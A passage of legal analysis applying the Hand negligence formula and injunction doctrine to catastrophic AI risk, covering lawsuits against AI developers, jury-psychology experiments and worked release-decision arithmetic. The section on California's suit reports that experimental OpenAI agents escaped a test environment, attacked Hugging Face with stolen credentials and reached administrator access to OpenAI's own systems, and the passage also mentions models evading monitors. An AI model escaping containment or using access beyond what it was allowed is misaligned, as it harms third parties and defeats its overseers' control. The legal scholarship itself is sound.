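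The American case was *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who had no lawyer, sued in Hawaii under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the federal government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate about the collider was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because the government's part in the project was too small for the Act to apply, which left the court without jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner's speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing, the right to bring the case.

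Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. Even a victory for the plaintiffs might not have achieved much, since the Act only requires the government to complete its study before going ahead.

Johnson therefore considers whether a court can forbid conduct simply because it is negligent. He finds that courts can, but rarely do. When a plaintiff asks for an injunction, the injury is uncertain, unlike in an ordinary negligence case, where everyone knows that someone was hurt. People also seldom know in advance who will injure them, and when they do, they can usually rely on the police or a regulator. These practical reasons are weaker for AI, because everyone knows which companies build frontier models, and no American regulator has to approve a model before its release.

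Johnson's best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A mining company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that supported a mountainside next to a railway. The railway feared landslides, and equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge refused an injunction because it would hurt the mine far more than it would help the railway. He thought a landslide was unlikely to happen just as a train was passing.

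The Sixth Circuit reversed. It accepted that the odds were against a disaster, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this is much stricter than the Hand formula, because neither the probability of harm nor the burden of preventing it would matter. No court could apply it consistently, since trains and mines also kill people in ordinary operation. The facts were also less extreme than the court's language, because the trial judge had found that some slipping of the mountainside was probable, so the only remote event was a train passing at the wrong moment. That is better evidence of danger than anyone had about the collider.

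### How extinction affects the balance of hardships

A plaintiff who fears an imminent catastrophe would ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct until the trial ends. The hearing can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice, and the order can last for years. Judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker case on the other.

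Under a version of the test that Johnson examines, a plaintiff can win by raising "serious questions" about the merits, as long as the balance of hardships tips "sharply" in the plaintiff's favor. An injunction against the collider would have idled thousands of people and delayed important discoveries for years. Without an injunction, everyone might die. Johnson has no doubt that this tips the balance far enough. The case then depends on whether the danger raises serious questions, and a judge cannot settle that by checking the physics.

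Johnson compares the hardships without first discounting extinction by its probability. He argues in a note that discounting would hardly matter, because the harm is so great that it tends to outweigh even an enormous discount. This is true for some values of L but not for others. CERN's budget was about $900 million a year, which is a rough estimate of the cost of stopping its work for a year. At the working figure of $100 quadrillion, a year-long injunction would be worthwhile if it prevented a risk greater than about 1 in 110 million. If the risk was 1 in a trillion, the expected loss would be only $100,000, and the balance of hardships would strongly favor CERN. Johnson's own total for the next five billion years is $3.87 septillion, which would make the expected loss from the same risk almost $4 trillion.

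The balance of harms therefore depends on whether the judge discounts a harm by its probability and whether the judge counts future generations, and the injunction test settles neither question. If the judge does not discount, a plaintiff can satisfy this part of the test by describing a way for the world to end, however unlikely.

The Supreme Court has made this harder in federal courts. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effects of naval sonar on whales, it held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Some federal courts still let a plaintiff raise serious questions about the merits instead of showing likely success, but the plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, extinction is not likely in any ordinary sense, however large the expected loss.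 A plaintiff would do better to show that smaller harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, are likely to continue.

### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The title page of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites only that California statute and does not mention negligence. The statute forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

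The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that same week, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning supports Weil's claim that some of the risk is uninsurable. The other statements help to show foresight, but they don't show how much any one model adds to the risk.

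According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, relying on both past incidents and possible future harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) adds that the nonprofits also allege interference with people's use of their computers.

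The nonprofits also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. Like negligence plaintiffs, the nonprofits therefore need an injury of their own, though it can be much smaller than the catastrophe they fear.

Courts are still likely to do some weighing of harm against benefit. Under one test that California courts use, a business practice is unfair if its harm outweighs its usefulness. Courts also weigh harm against social value when they decide whether an interference is unreasonable enough to be a nuisance. Both tests resemble the Hand formula, but they compare a whole activity's harm with its benefits instead of considering one untaken precaution. Courts that apply them therefore examine the activity level, which negligence courts usually avoid.

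That helps the nonprofits, who say that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, because the nonprofits don't have to identify a safeguard that would have worked. But it also lets the companies point to all the benefits of future models, including medical research. If an order cost each of the five companies $1.5 billion a month, as in the earlier example of a delayed model, the total would be $90 billion in a year. At the working figure for L, the order would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million to be worth that cost, before counting what users would lose.

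Suing all five together weakens the defense that holding back is pointless because another company would release a similar model. The order would bind all five, so no defendant could point to the other four. Each could still point to companies outside the suit, including those in China.

The case is at its earliest stage. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits filed it, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

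### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Four days later, California sued OpenAI in the same court over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI was testing experimental models in July 2026 in an environment that was supposed to contain them, but hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness to get into Hugging Face's servers.

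California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, yet removed safeguards during training and testing, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that similar attacks were discovered later, including one on a foreign government's health database and another that gave agents administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

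These allegations would fit easily into a negligence suit because they describe a known danger and precautions that OpenAI could have taken, such as a better sandbox and closer monitoring. But California relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not have to prove how much Hugging Face lost. Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim for that loss, and would face the same questions as the hospital chain.

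California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. This part of the case requires no estimate of the probability of catastrophe or the size of the loss. If OpenAI promised close monitoring and did not provide it, the state could win even if the danger was small.

California's case focuses less on extinction than the nonprofits' suit does. California quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but most of its case concerns cyberattacks that have already happened. That makes the danger easier to prove. It also makes a narrower order more likely, because a judge could require better containment and monitoring without stopping development.

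The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. Boone quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. Industry custom is unlikely to be a complete defense, but the improvements could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary.

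Other plaintiffs have tried to stop OpenAI. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American article by the plaintiff in a Hawaii suit, lists claims of negligent design, public nuisance and failure to warn. The negligence claim accuses OpenAI of putting commercial interests ahead of safety. To succeed, the plaintiff would still have to show that this caused an injury.

Florida may get a ruling before either of the November suits. It sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties over harm to ChatGPT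 users and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Like Florida, these states sued over injuries that people say they have already suffered, and also asked for an order to prevent a much larger danger.

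## How judges and jurors weigh risk in practice

If the hospital chain's claim over the escaped agents went to trial, a jury would normally decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The judge would probably not mention the Hand formula, since standard jury instructions almost never contain it. The verdict would therefore reflect the formula only as far as jurors reasoned that way on their own.

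### What lay people do with B, P and L

In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Yale Law Journal, 2025), Jaeger tested whether people reach the formula's answers when they have all its numbers. In five experiments, 1,046 American adults each read one short case online that stated the cost of a precaution the defendant had not taken, how much more likely the harm was without it, and how large the harm would be. Participants then rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent.

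Jaeger compared two theories. On the economic theory, all that matters is whether B is less than PL. On the Kantian theory, which Wright defends, it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people who have not agreed to it, so P and L matter in themselves and the burden matters little or not at all. To separate the theories, Jaeger set the low burden so that the precaution always passed the Hand test and the high burden so that it always failed. If participants followed the formula, changing P or L should have made no further difference.

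In the landslide case, a farmer chose a risky farming method, and a landslide destroyed a neighbor's barn. In the first experiment, the safer method cost an extra $6 or $100,000, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. In the cricket case, a ball injured someone in a park because the owner of the cricket ground had not put up a net. The net cost $4 or $14,400, the chance of an injury was 1% or 40%, and the loss from the injury was $600 or $24,000. The table gives the average ratings.

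| Experiment | Low / high burden | High / low probability | Large / small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landslide | 5.95 / 4.35 | 5.63 / 4.67 | No significant effect |
| 2. Cricket, individual owner | 7.00 / 6.17 | 6.82 / 6.35 | 6.96 / 6.21 |
| 3. Cricket, company owner | No significant effect | 7.16 / 6.47 | No significant effect |
| 4. Landslide, new figures | 5.51 / 4.72 | 5.82 / 4.41 | Not tested separately |
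| 5. Landslide, with the calculation done | 6.26 / 4.95 | 6.07 / 5.13 | Not tested separately |

Probability affected the ratings in every experiment, even the fifth, which told participants which method cost-benefit analysis favored. Setting aside the other factors, probability accounted for 2% to 10% of the variation in ratings. The burden accounted for 3% to 15% in the four experiments where it had an effect. In one version of the case in the first experiment, the farmer did not spend $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. Of the participants who read that version, 44% thought the farmer negligent.

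These results partly support both theories. Burden, probability and loss together never explained more than 21% of the variation. In the second experiment, 69% of participants found the owner negligent even when the net was expensive and the injury was both unlikely and minor. Under either theory, the owner would not be negligent in that case. Jaeger suggests that some people may in effect be applying strict liability.

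The fifth experiment bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Participants tended to find negligence if the precaution was cheap or the harm was likely. The average rating fell on the defendant's side of the scale only when an expensive precaution would have prevented an unlikely harm, and then only slightly, at 4.08. Jaeger notes the resemblance to Lord Reid's reasoning in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* that a small risk did not excuse omitting an easy precaution. On this pattern, a jury might find a developer negligent for skipping a $10 million test but not for refusing a $9 billion delay, even if the Hand test clearly required both.

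The evidence gives less support to a plaintiff who relies on the size of the loss. A hundredfold increase in the loss (L) made no difference in the first experiment, and L affected the ratings only in the second. Jaeger offers an explanation from psychology. Most people would rather take a 45% chance of losing $6,000 than a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected losses are equal, so probability seems to trouble them more than size. But L did affect yes-or-no verdicts in the third experiment. Jaeger also describes a 1988 study in which Karlovac and Darley generally found lower negligence ratings when the expected damage was less severe, at least at some levels of precaution.

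These experiments tested much likelier and less severe harms than those at issue in an AI case. The smallest probability that Jaeger tested was 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times one in a million, and nobody in the experiments faced death. Participants also made their judgments without hearing from lawyers or deliberating, though Jaeger cites research in which juries usually adopt the position most of their members held at the start.

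The experiments are closer to the hospital chain's case. A $200 million sandbox would have avoided an expected loss of only $20 million from the break-in, so the developer passes the Hand test unless the jury counts the risk of extinction. Jurors like Jaeger's participants might find negligence anyway. In the farm case, 44% found negligence even though the precaution cost 125 times the expected loss it would have avoided, compared with ten times for the sandbox. The 40% chance of a break-in is also high, and the defendant is a company, the only kind of defendant for which the cost of the precaution had no detectable effect.

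Lawyers can also make a probability look larger or smaller by how they present it. Jaeger imagines a product with 100,000 users that adds 0.1% to each user's chance of injury. The defense would cite the 0.1%, and the plaintiff would cite 100 extra injuries. A lawyer could likewise present a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from an AI model as 8,200 expected deaths. This could mislead a jury into thinking that about 8,200 people would die. The product would injure about 100 people a year, but the AI model would almost certainly kill nobody and might kill everyone.

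### The Pinto and companies that do the calculation

The Ford Pinto case is the best-known example of a jury judging a company that had weighed lives against costs. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. According to the appeal court's account, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made him accept a reduction of the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

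Ford calculated that a safer design would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million for the whole industry. It expected the change to prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. At $200,000 a death and $67,000 a burn, it put the benefits at $49.5 million. Since the change would cost more than that, the Hand test would not have required it.

It is doubtful that the verdict was a rejection of the formula, though people often treat it as one. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains that Ford used these figures to argue against a federal rule for all manufacturers, and took the value of a life from the regulator. That value was very low, equal to about $1.6 million in today's money, or roughly a ninth of the Department of Transportation's current figure. At the current figure, preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth about $320 million in the dollars of the time, and the ordinary Hand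 formula would have required the change.

Later juries also punished carmakers that had compared costs with risks. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door latch was allegedly defective. A new latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's death, when they should compare the total cost for all vehicles with the injuries the new part would be expected to prevent.

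To test whether a company's risk analysis itself provokes jurors, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. In some versions, the company had analyzed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when it had, and even a sound analysis gave the company no protection. Awards were higher when the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do, because participants took that value as a starting point for the punishment.

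MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result was no surprise after the outcry over the Pinto. Vidmar (2004) is more critical in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* of the wider research program, which Exxon largely paid for. Its mock trials were very brief and left out things a real jury would hear, such as the defendant's own arguments about damages. Real punitive awards were also uncommon. Florida's state courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, only about 7% of them in product cases. Viscusi's experiments therefore give a company reason to worry about its own analysis, but they are poor evidence of how much a real jury would award.

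Fear of such awards may still change what companies do. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that carmakers stopped studying the costs and benefits of safety because juries had punished them for it. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, after at least 13 deaths. Its 315-page report on the failure mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen but knew that nothing would. Viscusi's explanation is plausible, though a company can neglect safety for many other reasons.

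An AI developer faces the same difficulty in a more extreme form. Suppose it multiplied 8.2 billion lives by $13 million per life and a one-in-a-million risk, got an expected loss of $107 billion, and released the model because it expected $200 billion in benefits. It would have followed the Hand formula, but its calculation would look terrible to a jury. Doing no calculation is risky too, since reasonable care sometimes requires finding out how dangerous a product is. Viscusi would give companies legal protection for their risk analyses. Courts could do this without excusing bad decisions, by letting jurors punish a company for what it chose to do but not for weighing the costs.

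### Comparing individuals instead of totals

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains the Pinto verdict differently. Its argument is that Ford went wrong by comparing totals before it had compared individuals. The proposed test has three steps:

1. Compare the person who would bear the largest share of the precaution's cost with the person who faces the largest expected loss without it. If one clearly has more at stake, that person's side wins.
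2. If the two are roughly equal, set them aside and compare the next pair.
3. If every pair is roughly equal, compare the totals as usual.

In one example, a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of $10,000 in damage to one neighbor's property. The expected loss is $1,000, so the ordinary formula excuses the company. But the cost to each of its 100 shareholders is only $10.01, far less than the neighbor's expected loss of $1,000, so the company is negligent under the new test.

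The suit over Scripto's utility lighters, which people use to light grills and candles, passes both tests. According to the plaintiff's evidence, the total cost of childproofing would have been at most a quarter of what it would have saved. Childproofing would have added one to five cents to the cost of each lighter, while the article puts the average expected loss at $60 for someone exposed to the danger. The parties later settled.

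The Pinto case is less clear. At Ford's own values, the expected loss was about $4.40 a car, less than the $11 cost of the change. The article reaches $17.50 by raising the value of a life to $1 million, and argues that the figure would be even higher for the most exposed buyer. That may be right, but a higher value of life would also have changed the result under the ordinary formula.

The new test usually favors the developer when the risk is extinction. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. The total expected benefit is $107 billion, but each person's share is only $13. If the developer's founder owns a tenth of the company, the founder's share of the cost is $100 million. The founder has far more at stake than anyone else, so the developer may omit a safeguard worth over a hundred times its cost. The test would still favor the developer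 if the safeguard removed a 1% risk of extinction, because each person's expected loss would then be $130,000.

This resembles another of the article's examples, in which a stationer could spend $10,000 to protect about a million customers from a 1% chance of a one-dollar papercut. The total expected loss slightly exceeds the cost, but it seems harsh to make one person pay $10,000 to spare others a cent each. The test treats extinction the same way because it discounts each person's death by its probability before comparing people. It protects those who bear much more of a danger than others do, but extinction threatens everybody.

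The result changes if many people share the cost. If 100 million people owned the company equally through pension funds, each would pay $10 to avoid an expected loss of $13 per person. Those amounts are close enough to count as equal, so the court would go on to compare the totals and find the developer negligent. The article also suggests that courts might tolerate a larger gap between individuals when the gap between the totals is larger. It assumes that everyone is equally rich, but a billionaire might hardly notice losing $100 million. A court could use either point to justify comparing the totals, but it would have to decide how much inequality to tolerate, which the article deliberately leaves open.

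The comparison could favor release again if a patient is waiting for a new treatment. If delaying a model lowered the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $130,000, ten thousand times the $13 at stake for each person in the example above. For a danger that everyone shares, the ordinary formula seems the better guide because it at least includes the number of people who would die.

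### Custom, standards and a developer's own promises

When neither side has good numbers, courts often start with what others in the trade do. The Restatement treats following a custom as evidence of reasonable care and departing from one as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

The leading authority on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Hand decided in 1932. Tugs without radios towed coal barges into a gale off the East Coast, and two of the barges sank. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a set was cheap compared with the barges and cargo it could save. Hand held the tugs liable, writing that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The case was easier to decide than its reputation suggests, because Hand also found that the trade had no settled custom on radios.

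Custom may influence juries more than this rule implies. In two earlier experiments with 210 people, published in 2021, Jaeger gave participants B, P, L and the percentage of people who would have taken the precaution. The percentage affected their judgments of negligence, but whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. An AI developer would therefore benefit a good deal from showing that its rivals ran the same tests. But so few companies build frontier models that one rival with a stronger sandbox could be enough to show that the precaution was practical.

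Written standards can serve the same purpose as custom. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. In 2023, AI companies had also committed to the White House to work on shared safety standards, such as the NIST framework.

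Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty of care and is liable for the damage that follows. They thought many companies were already in breach, unless those companies had private plans. Since then, some states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

A voluntary standard can still matter in court. A plaintiff could use the NIST document to show that experts had recommended a precaution and that the developer could have known about it. The plaintiff could also cite *The T.J. Hooper* to answer the defense that no other company had taken the precaution.

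Omitting one of the NIST framework's suggestions is not automatically careless, because NIST tells organizations to apply the framework as best suits their needs and resources. The plaintiff would also have to prove causation. If the hospital chain complained that the developer had no plan for halting the tests, it would need evidence that a plan would have led the developer to halt them before the agents escaped. A plan that left "unacceptable" undefined might not have done so.

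A developer's published commitments are usually more specific. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons until outside experts have tested its filters. It then skips the tests to meet a launch date, and someone uses the model in an attack. The promise identifies the untaken precaution and shows that the company foresaw the danger. It is also some evidence that the company thought the precaution worth the burden, so the jury has less need for a numerical estimate of P.

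Courts commonly admit a defendant's internal rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard. A company may promise more than reasonable care requires, and if every broken promise counted as negligence, companies would promise less. The developer could also explain that it had since found a better test. That explanation would be more convincing if the developer had written it down before the launch.

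### Hindsight and small probabilities

Judges and juries may overestimate how likely an accident was once it has happened, but they may dismiss a small probability altogether if the accident hasn't happened yet.

In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert describes hindsight bias as the tendency to think an event was more likely than it would have seemed beforehand. Jaeger cites several experiments in which people's judgments of a precaution depended on what happened later, though legally they should not. In *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, Viscusi found a form of hindsight bias in a sample of almost 100 judges.

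The evidence that people neglect small probabilities is more mixed. In Jaeger's experiments, participants were more lenient toward defendants who created small risks, even when the precaution was worth its cost. But in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that jurors showed a "zero-risk mentality", an unwillingness to accept any risk, and that judges were less prone to it. Jurors made their largest errors in applying negligence rules when the probability was low and the loss large. The judges in Viscusi's other study also made systematic errors about such events. A juror might therefore dismiss a one-in-a-million risk of extinction or refuse to tolerate it, possibly depending on how a lawyer presents the number.

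The two biases will seldom cancel out, because they affect different suits. In the hospital chain's case, hindsight might lead jurors to put the chance of a break-in at 80% instead of 40%. That would raise the expected loss avoided to $40 million, still only a fifth of the cost of the sandbox. Hindsight would not raise their estimate of the risk of extinction, since extinction did not happen. They might take the limited damage as a sign that the larger danger was never real. After a disaster that killed millions, the same jurors might think any competent developer would have foreseen it.

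When a plaintiff seeks an injunction to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, a judge normally decides, and hindsight has much less influence. Errors about small probabilities then matter most. A judge can wrongly refuse the order by treating a one-in-a-million risk as zero, or grant it regardless of the burden by insisting on complete safety.

Forecasts and test results from before a release can help correct for hindsight, because they show what a reasonable developer could have known at the time.

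## Applying the test to the release of a frontier model

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model and could spend three more months testing it. It releases the model straight away instead. Someone later sues and pleads the three-month delay as the untaken precaution. Every input is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The delay would cost the developer $3 billion in lost profit.
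- Releasing the model now adds a 1-in-100,000 risk of human extinction.
- Three more months of testing, with repairs to whatever it found, would remove a tenth of that risk, so ΔP is 1 in a million.
- The delay would not affect the risk in any other way.

At the working figure of $100 quadrillion for L, the break-even probability is 3 in 100 million. The delay would lower the risk by 33 times that much. It would cost $3 billion and avoid an expected loss of $100 billion, so the developer was negligent under the test. The table repeats the test with one assumption changed in each row.

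| Reading | B | L | Break-even probability | Expected loss avoided | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working figure, developer's own cost | $3 billion | $100 quadrillion | 3 in 100 million | $100 billion | Yes |
| Posner's figure for extinction | $3 billion | $600 trillion | 5 in a million | $600 million | No |
| Recoverable damages only | $3 billion | $100 billion | 3 in 100 | $100,000 | No |
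| Delayed public benefits included | $303 billion | $100 quadrillion | 3 in a million | $100 billion | No |
| A rival releases the same day | $3 billion | $100 quadrillion | 3 in 100 million | Zero or less | No |

The developer is negligent in one of the five rows. If the release were ten times as dangerous, ΔP would be 1 in 100,000, and the developer would also be negligent on Posner's figure and with the public benefits included. If it were one-hundredth as dangerous, the developer would not be negligent in any row.

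The row for recoverable damages is based on the assumption that victims could collect at most $100 billion. A court should not use this row to judge breach, because L there means foreseeable harm, but a developer that cared only about liability would make roughly this calculation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what the company is worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair.

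A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would require the other frontier companies to cover the rest if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, with riskier companies paying larger shares. With five companies able to pay $100 billion each, the recoverable damages would be $500 billion and the break-even probability would fall to 6 in 1,000, which is still 6,000 times the ΔP in the example. The company that caused the disaster would pay no more than before, but its competitors would have a reason to want it to finish its tests.

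In the row for public benefits, people lose an assumed $300 billion of benefits while they wait, and the court counts this loss, as Perry recommends. The delay then costs three times what it saves. But $300 billion is a very generous figure for one model. It equals more than 1% of the world's output over three months, and it covers only benefits beyond those of older models. The developer is negligent again if the public's loss is below $97 billion, or about 0.35% of world output over the same period, and no jury could measure a new model's contribution that precisely.

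In the last row, a rival releases an equally dangerous model on the same day, and anyone who would have misused the developer's model uses the rival's instead. Testing the developer's model for longer would therefore not lower the risk. If customers also switch to a rival with weaker safeguards because of the delay, ΔP is negative.

### The argument that nearly every release is negligent

At the working figure for L, there nearly always seems to be a further precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent. A developer that waited three months before release could have waited six, and one that ran a hundred tests could have run another. If the extra test cost $1 million, it would be worth the money if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100 billion. The plaintiff's lawyer only has to name a test that the developer did not run, so no developer could release a frontier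 model without being negligent.

This argument depends on a court being willing to add up losses across the whole population. Ramakrishnan offers some support for that. He believes that justice between the injurer and the injured is at the core of tort law, but he finds it plausible that for risks as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and benefiting society as a whole matter far more.

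The argument also depends on precautions continuing to reduce the risk, however many the developer has already taken. Suppose each round of testing takes three months, costs $3 billion and removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Another round is worth its cost until the remaining risk falls below 3 in 10 million. That takes 34 rounds, or eight and a half years, by which time the model would be long obsolete. If each round removed half of the remaining risk, the developer could stop after eight rounds, or two years. If the loss were valued at Posner's $600 trillion and each round removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the test would not require even the first round.

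The Hand test eventually stops requiring more testing, at a point that depends on how quickly testing stops finding new problems. Testing may stop finding problems while much of the risk remains, if no existing test can reveal the remaining dangers. A plaintiff would then have to argue that the release itself was negligent, rather than that the developer should have tested more.

The argument is weakest when the precaution is one more small test, because a plaintiff has to offer some evidence that the test would have helped. Judges can also stop a weak claim before it reaches a jury by ruling that the evidence could not support a finding of breach. Ramakrishnan suggests that they may need to do this fairly often in AI cases, so that fear of liability doesn't keep useful abilities off the market.

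An older rule about natural disasters may also help developers. Under a comment in the Second Restatement, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), nobody has to guard against natural forces so unusual that the burden would be "out of all proportion" to the chance of their occurring and the harm they might do. This can apply even to an event that has happened before, if the total burden of constantly guarding against it would be too great. A developer could similarly object that the list of possible tests is endless. But the burden still has to be compared with the size of the risk, and spending $1 million on a test is not out of proportion to a risk of extinction unless the test would have been practically useless.

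A more serious problem is that the same reasoning can also be used to show that waiting is negligent. Suppose there is a 2-in-a-million chance that, during the three months, the world will need this model to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Testing removes a risk of 1 in a million, but the delay adds a risk of 2 in a million, so waiting increases the expected loss by $100 billion and would be negligent. The developer has to either release the model or wait, and someone can make either choice look negligent by imagining a one-in-a-million danger.

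A court can avoid this contradiction only by estimating the net effect of the delay, which requires evidence about both dangers. The evidence will often be better for one danger than the other. Tests might show that the model helps people make pathogens or evades its monitors. By contrast, the delay would do harm only if the pandemic began during those three months and this model could help fight it when older models could not. The developer could also lower the risk of waiting by giving vaccine researchers early access.

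When a model can find weaknesses in software, the danger of delaying its release may be as well documented as the danger of releasing it, because defenders need time to repair their systems. Even then, giving defenders early access might provide most of the benefit without a public release.

Nobody is likely to sue a developer for waiting, because American law seldom makes people pay for failing to help strangers. The risk of waiting matters mainly as a defense for a developer that released its model without waiting. To use that defense, the developer would need evidence about its own model and the three months, just as the plaintiff needs evidence about the tests.

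### The argument that almost no release is negligent

A developer's lawyer could answer that nobody can prove ΔP, that the benefits of a frontier model are vast, and that rivals will release similar models anyway. If all of this is true, hardly any release is negligent.

Although ΔP is hard to prove, a plaintiff can show breach without proving that the testing would probably have lowered the risk of extinction, because breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the evidence available. With the figures in the first row of the table, even a 3% chance that testing would lower the risk by 1 in a million justifies spending $3 billion.

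Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. He proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, without expert evidence about the developer's testing. In his view, such a malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. This rule would help that user's family, but it would be little help in showing that three more months of testing would have lowered the risk of extinction.

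A judge who wanted to protect developers could also call a catastrophe unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts sometimes do this when they think liability would be unfair or undesirable. They expect the label to be harder to apply to serious misuse of AI, because companies and experts have publicly warned about such misuse.

The defense based on vast benefits works only if the court counts the public's losses, which courts seldom do. It also covers only the benefits that people lose because of the delay. If a model would eventually help to cure a disease, waiting three months postpones the cure by at most three months, so the developer cannot count the whole value of the cure as part of B. The defense does not apply to a precaution that would not delay the release.

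The defense based on rivals works better for misuse than for loss of control. It also adds less to the defense based on benefits than the developer might hope, because a rival's model would replace some of the benefits as well as some of the danger. Suppose it would replace 90% of the danger and 90% of the public benefits. The cost of the delay would fall from $303 billion to $33 billion and the expected loss avoided from $100 billion to $10 billion, so the delay would still cost about three times what it saves.

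### Cheap precautions and refusing to release

Much of the disagreement disappears if the plaintiff pleads a cheaper precaution than a delay. Suppose an outside review costs $20 million, fits into the schedule and would also remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose too that never releasing the model would remove all of the risk, a generous assumption because the developer could still use the model internally. Never releasing it would cost the developer $20 billion over 20 months and, at the same monthly rate as before, cost the public $2 trillion.

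The table shows how large the total risk from the release must be before each precaution is worth its cost.

| Untaken precaution | Working figure for L, developer's own cost | Posner's figure, developer's own cost | Working figure for L, public benefits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Three-month delay | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
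| No release | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

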